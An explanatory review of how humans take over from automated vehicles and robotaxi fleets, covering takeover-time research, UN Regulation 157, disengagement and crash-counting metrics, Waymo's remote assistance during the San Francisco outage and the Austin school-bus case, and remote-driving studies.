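The experts in YRC-Bench are programs. Those in the mazes and video games are controllers trained on the test tasks, and those in the robot-arm tasks follow hand-written rules with access to the simulator. Using programs makes large tests practical. Evaluating one policy at all six penalties for asking for help takes 9,600 episodes, which a computer can run in parallel and repeat under the same conditions. A person would need weeks and would probably play differently by the end.

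A simulated expert takes over within a single step, already has all the information it needs, and never gets tired or distracted. A coordination policy can therefore hand over control for three steps, take it back for two and hand it over again without any added penalty. A person would need time to look at the scene and work out what was wrong, and might make a mistake. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may not capture human variability and bias, and that the real burden of asking for help changes with the circumstances.

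Some policies trained with a simulated expert work with a real person. *Learning When to Ask for Help* (Igbinedion, 2023) trained a robot navigation system to request help from a program that calculated the shortest path. In simulated buildings, the system's success rate rose from 52% to 91%, with the program in control 30% of the time. In a different simulated building, with a person providing the help by joystick, the system succeeded in 93% of episodes, compared with less than 10% on its own. The person was in control 23% of the time.

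However, the person already knew the building, and the task was to find a way around stationary walls and furniture. A slow answer does little harm in such a task, but on a road the scene keeps changing while the person works out what to do.

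## How quickly and how well a person in the vehicle takes over

Takeover time, the most common measure of how people resume control, is a poor guide to safety on its own. A driver can have both hands on the wheel soon after an alert and still not know what the alert was about.

### From the alert to stable control

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway while the person in the driver's seat reads messages on a phone. The system detects roadworks ahead and sounds an alert. The driver then has to

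1. notice the alert and stop reading
2. look at the road
3. put the phone down and move hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals
4. work out where the roadworks are, how fast the car is going and whether the next lane is free
5. choose between braking and changing lanes
6. carry out the manoeuvre and settle the car in its lane

The steps of a takeover overlap, and the driver's hands can reach the wheel well before the driver understands the scene. This understanding, called situation awareness, includes what is around the car and what is likely to happen next. Some of it fades while the car drives itself. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers checked the speedometer less often during automated driving than during manual driving or takeovers.

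Researchers disagree about which moment ends the takeover. In *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study of a Level 3 car, it ended when the driver pressed a pedal, turned the steering wheel or pushed a button on the wheel. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, the measured time ended when the driver pressed a "takeover" button. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) prefer the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually take this to be when the driver turns the wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10%.

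Liang and colleagues chose this definition partly because people take about the same time to get their hands and feet into position across situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A quick grab for the wheel is therefore weak evidence that the driver has understood the scene, and even a firm press on the brake may be a startled reaction.

People also need time to decide well. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, had people respond to an automated car's suggestions in the CARLA simulator, for example to avoid another car. The suggestions were sometimes wrong. When people had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices were close to the best ones by their own ratings of safety and time saved. With less time, they tended to take the simple, cautious option whatever the car suggested. Caution is often right, but a driver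 who always swerves away from an obstacle may hit someone else.

### How researchers test a takeover

Most of the evidence comes from driving simulators, where researchers can safely stage the same emergency for everyone. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) used a typical design. Each of 57 participants played a memory game while a simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. After 30 to 60 seconds, three beeps and a message prompted them to take over and change lanes to pass a crash, which the car would otherwise reach in seven seconds. Each participant did this nine times, with varying traffic and game difficulty.

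Studies like this one use some or all of these measures:

- Time budget: the time from the alert until the car would reach the hazard, or the limit of what the system can handle, at its current speed.
- Takeover time: the time from the alert to the driver's first conscious input.
- Takeover buffer: the time budget minus the takeover time. A budget of 7 seconds and a takeover time of 2.5 seconds leave a buffer of 4.5 seconds.
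- Minimum time to collision: the lowest value during the takeover of the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.
- Peak braking and steering angle: how abruptly the driver reacts.
- Lane deviation: how far the car strays from its proper position in the lane.
- Situation awareness: researchers may pause the simulation and ask where the other vehicles are, or infer awareness from eye movements.

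Improving one measure can worsen another. For example, a driver who brakes abruptly may keep a long minimum time to collision but leave the car behind little time to react.

Everyone in the 2025 experiment avoided the crash, but in heavier traffic drivers came closer to a collision, braked harder and steered more sharply. The memory game also shortened the minimum time to collision but had no clear effect on braking or steering. Liang and colleagues conclude that a buffer of five to six seconds works best. But everyone had the same seven-second budget, so the people with the longest buffers were those who reacted fastest, and they may have been more alert or faced easier traffic. The 2026 review describes an earlier experiment in which Li and colleagues compared buffers of three to six seconds. Four seconds was the shortest buffer that met the target for collisions.

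### How long takeovers take

The standard baseline is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The table shows how much the average takeover time changed when researchers varied one condition within a study.

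| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Alert that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 s |

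The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipated alerts and alert type come from five or fewer studies each.

Drivers given more time to take over use more of it, for instance to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, included in the 2026 review, the mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a time budget of 3 seconds to 2.98 seconds with 7 and 3.47 seconds with 11, then fell to 3.08 seconds with 15. A slow takeover with plenty of time may therefore be safer than a fast one in an emergency.

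Average takeover times can make takeovers look safer than they are, because some drivers take much longer than the rest and crashes are most likely to happen among them. Some studies also left out people who never reacted. Repeated testing can also make drivers look faster than they would be on the road, since they were about a second faster the second time. In the 2025 experiment, participants practiced for ten minutes and then did nine takeovers in one session, whereas the owner of a Level 3 car may go weeks without an alert.

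Simulator times do not transfer directly to real cars either. The review calculates a mean of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. Most of the drivers were probably test drivers, whose job is to watch the road, so their times are poor evidence of how quickly someone reading a phone would take over.

### Which hazards leave enough time

At 108 km/h (67 mph), a car travels 30 metres every second. During an average takeover of 2.72 seconds, it covers 82 metres before the driver's first conscious input. A stationary obstacle two seconds ahead is 60 metres away, so the car hits it at full speed before the driver does anything.

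Even a driver who reacts in 1.14 seconds has only about 26 of the 60 metres left for braking. Braking at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, the car would still hit the obstacle at about 80 km/h. Even if the driver reacted instantly, stopping within 60 metres would require braking at 7.5 m/s².

The next table gives the constant braking needed to stop before a stationary obstacle, assuming that the alert sounds straight away.

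| Time to the obstacle at the alert | Driver who takes 2.72 s | Driver who takes 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | Too late | Too late |
| 5 s | 6.6 m/s² | Too late |
| 7 s | 3.5 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |
| 10 s | 2.1 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |

Changing lanes can take less distance than stopping, but the driver first has to check that the other lane is free.

A driver who has been doing something else can therefore help when the system detects a closed lane from far away, when the weather worsens, when the road section where the system works is ending, or when the car has stopped and the system cannot find a way to continue. The driver cannot be the main protection against a pedestrian who steps out, a load that falls from a lorry or a car that cuts in. Liang and colleagues make the same distinction, and argue that in a sudden cut-in the system should alert the driver or take evasive action immediately.

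All this assumes that the system detects the problem early, which monitors often fail to do. In tests of two real cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the alert came only about half a second before the car left its lane, which is far too little warning.

### The transition demand in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It applies in Europe and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States. The regulation requires the system to issue an alert, called a transition demand, early enough for a safe handover, make it more insistent if the driver does not respond, and keep driving in the meantime.

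If the driver still does not take over, the system starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. It turns on the hazard lights and slows the car to a stop, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². After a severe fault, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. The higher speed more than doubles the distance a car covers before it stops. At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in 10 seconds and another 35 metres while braking at 4 m/s², about 200 metres in total. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking, more than half a kilometre in total.

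No car can reliably detect a fallen sofa from that distance. The regulation therefore requires the system to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver if a collision is imminent (an "emergency manoeuvre"). The 10 seconds are for problems that a car can safely approach while waiting for the driver to take over.

### Drivers who only supervise

At Level 2, the driver has to notice the problem without an alert. An attentive driver can respond sooner than one reading a phone, but automation makes it harder to stay attentive. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which drivers looked less at the centre of the road and became more tired as the level of automation rose. It also cites research in which Level 2 drivers sometimes took up other tasks, as if they had a Level 3 system.

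These experiments compared levels of automation rather than better and worse versions of one system, so they are only indirect evidence that attention drifts as a system improves. Such drift is plausible because a better system needs correcting less often. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would have to step in about 150 times if the system made a serious mistake every 100 km, but would have to watch all year for a single mistake if it made one every 15,000 km.

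Some users say they don't relax when the software is driving. In interviews for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software described supervising it as a different kind of work from driving. One compared it to having "almost 2 sets of drivers", and another said they were always looking for mistakes. These are self-reports, not measurements of attention.

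In 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot system in which it had analysed 956 Tesla crashes and sorted 467 of them into three main groups. In 211, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path, and NHTSA linked such crashes to drivers who were not engaged. Another 145 involved a loss of grip. In the remaining 111, the driver had unintentionally switched off automatic steering by turning the wheel while the cruise control stayed on, and so had taken over the steering without realising it.

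Driver monitoring is meant to catch inattention early. A camera tracks where the driver is looking, and the car warns the driver if they look away for too long. The best argument for it is that a camera can detect the causes of the largest delays. Holding a phone adds more than a second to the average takeover time, and so does having closed eyes. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning drivers from using handheld devices if they may have to take over urgently.

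In support of its driver monitoring, Tesla reports in its *Article 39* dashboard that the monitor issued a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes made by FSD. Tesla takes this as evidence of high attentiveness. However, the figure counts only the inattention that the monitor detected, so a less sensitive monitor would make drivers look more attentive. A camera has more trouble detecting a driver who looks straight ahead while thinking about something else than one who looks away. The figure also doesn't show whether drivers responded better after receiving warnings.

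### What happens just after a supervising driver steps in

For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. About two-thirds involved manufacturers' own driver-assistance systems, and the rest involved openpilot, an add-on system. Each recording covers the 10 seconds before and after the system switched off. Many takeovers had no alert, so they lacked a common starting point for measuring takeover time.

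Wang and Zhou excluded planned manoeuvres, such as turning off the road, which left 6,206 takeovers. Of those that involved braking or steering, 65.6% began while the system was still on. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

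This does not mean that the drivers made things worse. They often stepped in because the gap was already closing, and braking takes time to work. With a gap s and a closing speed c, the time to collision begins to rise only when the car is slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than

c²/s

With a gap of 30 metres closing at 10 m/s, the driver must brake at about 3.3 m/s² to stop the time to collision from falling. Half that deceleration is just enough to avoid a collision, so the time to collision can keep falling for a while even if the driver is braking hard enough.

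The recordings also give some evidence of why drivers had to step in. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found that in 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded signals. The cause could be a sensor, the software that tracks vehicles, or the way the signals were recorded.

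### Disengagements per mile

Companies that test automated cars often publish disengagements per mile, which is how often the automation switches off or the test driver takes over. This rate depends on where the cars drive and when the test drivers step in, as well as on how good the system is, so a low rate does not prove that the system is good.

Suppose company A tests on quiet suburban roads and tells its drivers to intervene only when a crash is close. It records 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles. Company B tests in a busy city centre, tells its drivers to intervene at the first doubt, and records 100 over the same distance. Company B looks ten times worse, though its system may be better. It could also reduce its disengagements by telling drivers to wait longer, which would make its tests more dangerous.

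California used to require these counts but dropped them from its new rules for autonomous vehicles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that disengagement reports gave no "meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers.

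California now requires companies to report system failures that affect driving. With a test driver on board, a failure counts when a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably and the driver takes over in response. The reporting rules also cover collisions, hard braking, miles travelled and driverless cars becoming immobilised. The exact duties depend on the type of permit and whether the car needs a driver (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). Since 1 July 2026, police can also issue a notice when they see an automated car apparently break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

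The new measure removes much of the noise, but it may miss some of the failures that matter most for learned controllers. If a model plans a path into a closed lane with high confidence, every component may be working as designed. Whether the test driver's takeover counts as a response to a malfunction then depends on how the company interprets "malfunction". The new failure reports also leave out precautionary takeovers, even though these can prevent crashes. Companies had argued for the change, partly because disengagement reports were burdensome.

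### How long after a takeover a crash still counts

Crash totals for a driving system can leave out crashes that happen just after a driver takes over. If a driver takes over from a system that is heading for a barrier and hits the barrier two seconds later, the system was off at impact. Companies and regulators therefore count a crash as involving the system if it happens within a set time after the system switches off.

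Tesla's FSD safety statistics use a five-second window before a crash, while NHTSA requires companies to report crashes in which the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated this difference. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they argue that dangerous automated driving can force a driver to take over moments before a crash.

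The comparison between driving with and without the system can depend on how long after switch-off a crash still counts as the system's. In a hypothetical fleet that drives equal distances with and without the system, 100 crashes happen while the system is on or within 5 seconds after it is switched off, 20 more happen between 5 and 30 seconds after, and 200 others happen in manual driving. With a 5-second window, the 20 count as manual crashes, so the comparison is 100 to 220, and the system appears to have 55% fewer crashes. With a 30-second window, it is 120 to 200, or 40% fewer.

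Wang and Zhou's data suggest that five seconds covers the most dangerous moment of a typical takeover but not every conflict the driver is left to resolve. They estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts in which the car was still closing on another vehicle had not resolved after five seconds. These were conflicts rather than crashes, so we can't tell from this estimate how many crashes Tesla's five-second window leaves out. A thirty-second window will include some crashes unrelated to the system, such as one in which a driver takes over, drives normally for 25 seconds and then runs a red light. The longer window is reasonable for a regulator looking for possible defects, but the resulting total is not a count of crashes the system caused.

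The senators also object that Tesla compares its own airbag crashes with national data on tow-away crashes, a broader category that includes less severe crashes. Tesla considers the comparison with its own manually driven cars the most valid because the same equipment records both groups. That comparison avoids the mismatch between crash categories, but the choice of window still affects both sides. NHTSA's crash reports cannot settle the dispute because the agency does not require companies to report how many miles their cars have driven.

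## Remote operators behind driverless fleets

The human fallback for a driverless taxi is a remote operator, who may be on another continent. The operator either advises the car (remote assistance) or drives it (remote driving).

### A request for advice, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how the company's cars get advice. A car might need it when approaching roadworks where the cones are arranged unusually and its software cannot tell which lane is closed.

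1. The car sends an assistant a question, such as which lane the cones close. It may keep driving or stop while it waits.
2. The assistant opens live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The assistant can also rewind the video.
3. The car's software keeps processing new sensor data. If the scene becomes clear, the car continues without an answer, and Waymo says this is how the vast majority of such situations end.
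4. Otherwise the assistant answers the question, marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path.
5. The software checks the advice against its own information and then uses or rejects it.
6. If the car still cannot continue, Waymo may send roadside staff to move it.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote assistants do not watch the cars between requests. This fallback therefore starts only if the software detects a problem, so a car that enters the wrong lane without detecting the error will not request help.

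Remote driving needs a handover of control. For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), Wolf and Diermeyer asked nine specialists to lay out the steps of remote driving and remote assistance. In both, the car sends a notification and carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the specialists expected it to reach a safe state without help. The operator then assesses the scene before taking over. A remote driver sends continuous driving commands until the car is past the difficulty, then returns it to a safe state and asks the automation to resume. A remote assistant might instead set a few points for the car to follow.

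Robotaxi companies mostly report using remote assistance. Tesla was the main exception among seven companies that answered a US senator's questions in early 2026. Its operators can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Vay, a car-sharing company in Las Vegas, normally uses remote driving.

### Network delay and human delay

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The median one-way network delay was about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 milliseconds for assistants abroad. If the delay is the same in both directions, the network adds about 0.3 seconds to a question and its answer when the assistant is in the US, and 0.5 seconds when the assistant is abroad.

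These figures leave out the time a person needs to notice the request, look at several camera views, understand the question and choose an answer. An online test by Wolf and Diermeyer gives a rough idea of the scale: 36 people guided a car along about 50 metres of road by clicking on a series of photographs. The median time was 62 seconds with a full display and 41 seconds with one that showed less while the car drove itself. Everyone used the full display first and then repeated the same scene with the other, so practice may account for much of the improvement.

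A trained assistant answering a yes-or-no question should be much faster than these beginners. But even if the answer took only five seconds, having the assistant abroad would add only 0.2 seconds, or about 4%. A car at 30 km/h travels 42 metres in five seconds.

Remote assistance therefore does not protect against a hazard that appears at close range. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a pupil who had come out from between two cars. The pupil reported minor injuries. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a remote assistant helped after the collision by calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

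Network delay matters far more in remote driving because it affects every movement. At 35 mph, a car travels almost five metres in 300 milliseconds. The remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and the braking command then takes time to reach the car.

### When many cars ask at once

Whether one remote assistant for every 43 cars is enough depends on how often the cars need help, how long each request takes to answer, and whether requests arrive at the same time.

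In a hypothetical fleet of 600 cars, each car requests help once every two hours on average, which makes five requests a minute. If an answer takes an average of 30 seconds, five assistants can handle ten requests a minute, so they are busy half the time. If the requests are independent and the answer times vary randomly around that average, the standard queueing formula predicts that about 13% of requests have to wait for a free assistant, and that the average wait over all requests is less than two seconds.

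Now the power fails in a part of the city where 200 of the cars are working. After every five minutes of driving, each car needs an assistant to confirm that it may cross a junction where the traffic lights are out. If no car had to wait for an answer, the 200 cars would send 40 requests a minute, four times what the assistants can answer.

The queue does not grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Ten answers a minute shared among 200 cars means one answer per car every 20 minutes. Since each car drives for five of those minutes,

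time waiting = 200/10 − 5 = 15 minutes

and about 150 of the 200 cars are standing still at any moment. Better software that halved the need to ask, to once every ten minutes of driving, would still leave about 100 of them stationary. Keeping pace with the original 40 requests a minute would take at least 20 assistants, even if they did nothing else.

The staffing level in this example worked because requests from different cars rarely coincided. A power cut, flood or earthquake makes many cars request help at once, so there are too few assistants even though neither they nor the cars perform any worse.

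### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

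The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the company says that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that the slow answers added to the congestion.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* counts 63 reported cases in which cars stopped in intersections, fewer than one for every 100 successful crossings. But a stopped car can block every other road user at the intersection. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from reaching an active fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., and at 8:24 p.m. the chief executive wrote that all cars had pulled over or were heading back to base (Mass Transit's *CA* (2026)).

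The city's emergency workers also had to wait for Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo response during storms topic of San Francisco hearing*. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

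Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base, whereas Waymo says its assistants received more requests than they could answer. Both may have happened, but they call for different remedies. More assistants would shorten the queue, but a car with no connection has to get out of the way by itself.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is fair for the staffing and the late suspension of service, but the software determines when a car asks for confirmation. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Waymo told Reuters this procedure dates from its early deployment. A cautious check that has little effect on a small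 fleet can bring a large one to a halt.

Waymo has since updated its software to handle traffic lights that are out, and says it stays in contact with the authorities during large events. In January, it declined to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). California's new reporting rules cover immobilised driverless cars, so such figures should become harder to withhold.

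Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the city's Fourth of July celebrations. Lurie then asked California for statewide standards for automated vehicles during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The second incident isn't proof that a backlog of requests again caused the gridlock.

### A correct question and a wrong answer

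On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a stopped car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and the car acted on that answer. More staff would not have prevented the incident, because the assistant's answer was wrong.

NTSB investigators have not determined why the assistant gave that answer. Four cars had already passed the bus by the time the assistant replied, which may have made it look as if traffic was free to go. The question also combined two conditions, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would have made the mistake easier to catch.

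Network delay is an unlikely explanation. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene. The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so the case is not evidence against using assistants abroad either.

Waymo's software may reject a remote assistant's answer, and this protection should work when the advice conflicts with something the car measures well. If an assistant proposes a path through a parked lorry, for example, the sensors can show that the way is blocked. At the school bus, where the car followed the advice, the way past was physically clear. The car had asked about the signals, presumably because its software was unsure of them, so it had little independent evidence for overruling the answer.

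An invented example shows how much one answer can change. Suppose the software estimates a 60% chance that the signals are on, and assumes that assistants are right 99% of the time. After a "no", the chance falls to

0.6 × 0.01 / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5%

If the car acts on the more likely possibility, it now drives on. But if it treats passing a loading school bus as 100 times worse than waiting needlessly, it should still wait, because 1.5% × 100 is more than 98.5% × 1. It could ask a second assistant while it waits. The risk therefore depends on both how often assistants are wrong and how the software weighs their answers.

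By autumn 2026, the NTSB had published only preliminary findings. In January it expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months (CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*), which would put the final report in early 2027.

NHTSA's separate query into Waymo's school-bus recall, opened on 9 November, covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had received no citations over school buses since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Better detection of flashing lights might remove the need for remote help, but it would not correct an operator's wrong answer when a car still needs help.

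### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports their answers.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst-case delay |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US assistants | 150 ms | Not stated |
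| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 ms | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not provided | Not provided |
| Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

Markey's office argues that the wide range of delays exposes serious risks, and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Any delay in the table is probably tolerable when the car is stopped and the operator only has to answer a simple question. Tesla's missing figure matters most because its operators may drive the car.

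Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Those abroad need a local driving licence but not a US one. Markey's office objects that traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo says it checks assistants' driving and criminal records, tests them for drugs and colour blindness, and leaves emergencies to a specialised team based entirely in the US. A US licence would be some evidence that an assistant knows the rules on school buses, but it doesn't measure how well they judge a scene on a screen.

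The companies mainly replied that their assistants only give advice, and nearly all stressed that assistants do not drive. Every company also said that its automation would ignore dangerous advice. The school-bus case weakens this second claim more than the first, because the Waymo car was driving itself when it acted on the wrong answer. Several companies added that a car that loses contact with its assistants will usually pull over. That helps if the car can reach a place to pull over without assistance.

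All seven refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Without this figure, it is hard to judge from Waymo's staffing numbers how much its cars depend on people. Its fleet drives about four million miles a week. If all 70 assistants were always busy and each request took 30 seconds, they would handle about 1.4 million requests a week, or one every three miles. If they were busy a quarter of the time and each request took two minutes, they would handle one every 45 miles. Both rates are guesses, and the true rate could lie well outside this range.

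A low rate of requests for remote help would not necessarily mean that the cars need less help. A company could lower the rate by programming its cars to request help less often in uncertain situations, just as a test driver can reduce disengagements by waiting longer to step in.

### Remote drivers in Las Vegas

The best real-world evidence on remote driving comes from Vay's training drives in Las Vegas. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analyses 183 occasions on which a safety driver in the car overrode the remote driver. The data cover 25 trainees and 14,292 km between August 2023 and December 2024, an average of one intervention every 78 km.

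The remote drivers had three screens, a steering wheel, pedals and sound from the street. On-screen lines marked the car's planned path and a metre of clearance on each side. The drivers worked in daylight and without rain, on streets with a speed limit of 35 mph or less and a reliable connection.

Most interventions did not prevent a crash. In 104 cases, the car made other road users react, though not with an emergency manoeuvre, or committed a minor violation such as missing a stop sign, or would have done one of these if the safety driver had not stepped in. Only two cases carried a significant chance of damage to the car, and none fell into the classes for serious or fatal injuries.

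Braking was the main difficulty. The trainees often braked late for signs or were slow to respond to other road users. A separate analysis of 2,644 km driven by 20 remote drivers found 558 harsh braking events, and 11 of 19 surveyed drivers called braking a challenge. Remote drivers can't feel the car slow down, so they have to judge this from the video and indicators on the screen.

Interventions fell steeply over the first 400 km of remote driving and then levelled off. Hans and Adamy attribute this to learning, but some of the fall could have come from weaker trainees dropping out early, which would improve the average even if nobody got better. Not every trainee contributed equally to the later stages. If all 25 drivers had completed the stage from 500 to 800 km, they would have driven 7,500 km in it, but the dataset contains only 4,665 km.

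The analysis also excludes technical failures and other road users' mistakes. This makes sense for a study of human performance, but it means the result doesn't measure the whole system's risk. The study doesn't compare remote driving with the same people driving from inside the car, so it can't show how much distance itself worsens their driving. Hans worked in Vay's operational safety department, which gave him access to unusually detailed data but also makes independent replication desirable.

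None of this tests the emergency role people often have in mind for remote drivers. Vay's trainees were driving continuously and already knew what was happening around the car, whereas someone who connects to a robotaxi after it gets stuck has to work that out first.

### One assistant and up to four cars

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested how people cope when several cars need advice at the same time. In a simulator, 23 people with no experience of remote operation guided one to four cars through motorway roadworks. All the requests in a trial arrived at once, and participants had two minutes to deal with them.

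Each participant used three ways of giving a path:

- path planning, in which the person picks one of up to three paths suggested by the car
- waypoint guidance, in which the person clicks a series of points for the car to follow
- trajectory guidance, in which the person draws the path with the mouse

The cars handled speed and collision avoidance themselves.

| Method | Workload (out of 20, lower is better) | Usability (out of 100, higher is better) |
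|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 6.1 | 82.5 |
| Waypoint guidance | 8.0 | 65.2 |
| Trajectory guidance | 9.7 | 58.5 |

When participants chose from suggested paths, cars also waited the least and stayed closest to the middle of their lanes. Average workload across the three methods rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four. Participants missed more requests as the number of cars grew, especially when they had to draw the paths.

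Colley and colleagues conclude that handling several requests at once is feasible but lowers performance. The result suggests that cars should offer options wherever they can. However, the test favors path planning because it assumes that the car can still find a suitable path and only lacks the permission or confidence to take it. When the car has no good path to offer, the assistant still has to place points or draw.

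The limit of four cars isn't comparable with Waymo's 43 cars per assistant, since most of those 43 need no help at any given moment. ROADS is closer to a small version of the power outage, but with no network delay and with every car facing the same kind of problem. Participants were 24 years old on average and attempted each combination of method and number of cars only once. Trained staff might do better in a two-minute test, though perhaps not at the end of a long shift.

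### Rules for remote operators

The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance when Senator Markey published his findings in March 2026. He asked NHTSA to investigate the industry and said he was preparing a bill on operators' location and qualifications, network delay and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026)). In July, another federal proposal aimed to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency services (Pho (2026), *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, has called for requiring companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

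After the power outage, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was writing rules to hold remote drivers to high standards of "safety, accountability and responsiveness". A standard that covers only people who steer and brake would exclude remote assistants like the one who answered "No" in Austin.

Hans and Adamy noted in early 2025 that Germany was working on a legal basis for remote driving. German law also sets criteria for remote operators, and Wolf and Diermeyer cite a study that followed these by recruiting people with a university or state-certified technical degree. Markey, by contrast, emphasises a driving licence. A technical education may help an operator understand the system's limits, and a licence shows some knowledge of traffic rules, but neither tests whether someone answers correctly under time pressure.

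### Measures for a full evaluation

Network delay and the number of staff on duty are easy to report, but they reveal little about whether the fallback works. A full evaluation would also need

- the number of requests per thousand miles, by type, including those that the car resolved before anyone answered
- the time from request to answer and from answer to movement, with the slowest 1% as well as the median
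- the share of answers that are wrong, and how serious the consequences could be
- how often the software rejects advice, and whether it was right to do so
- how long cars stand in live traffic and how often they obstruct emergency vehicles
- results from drills in which many cars ask at once or lose their connection
- for remote driving, the total delay, harsh braking and interventions, compared with the same people driving from inside a car

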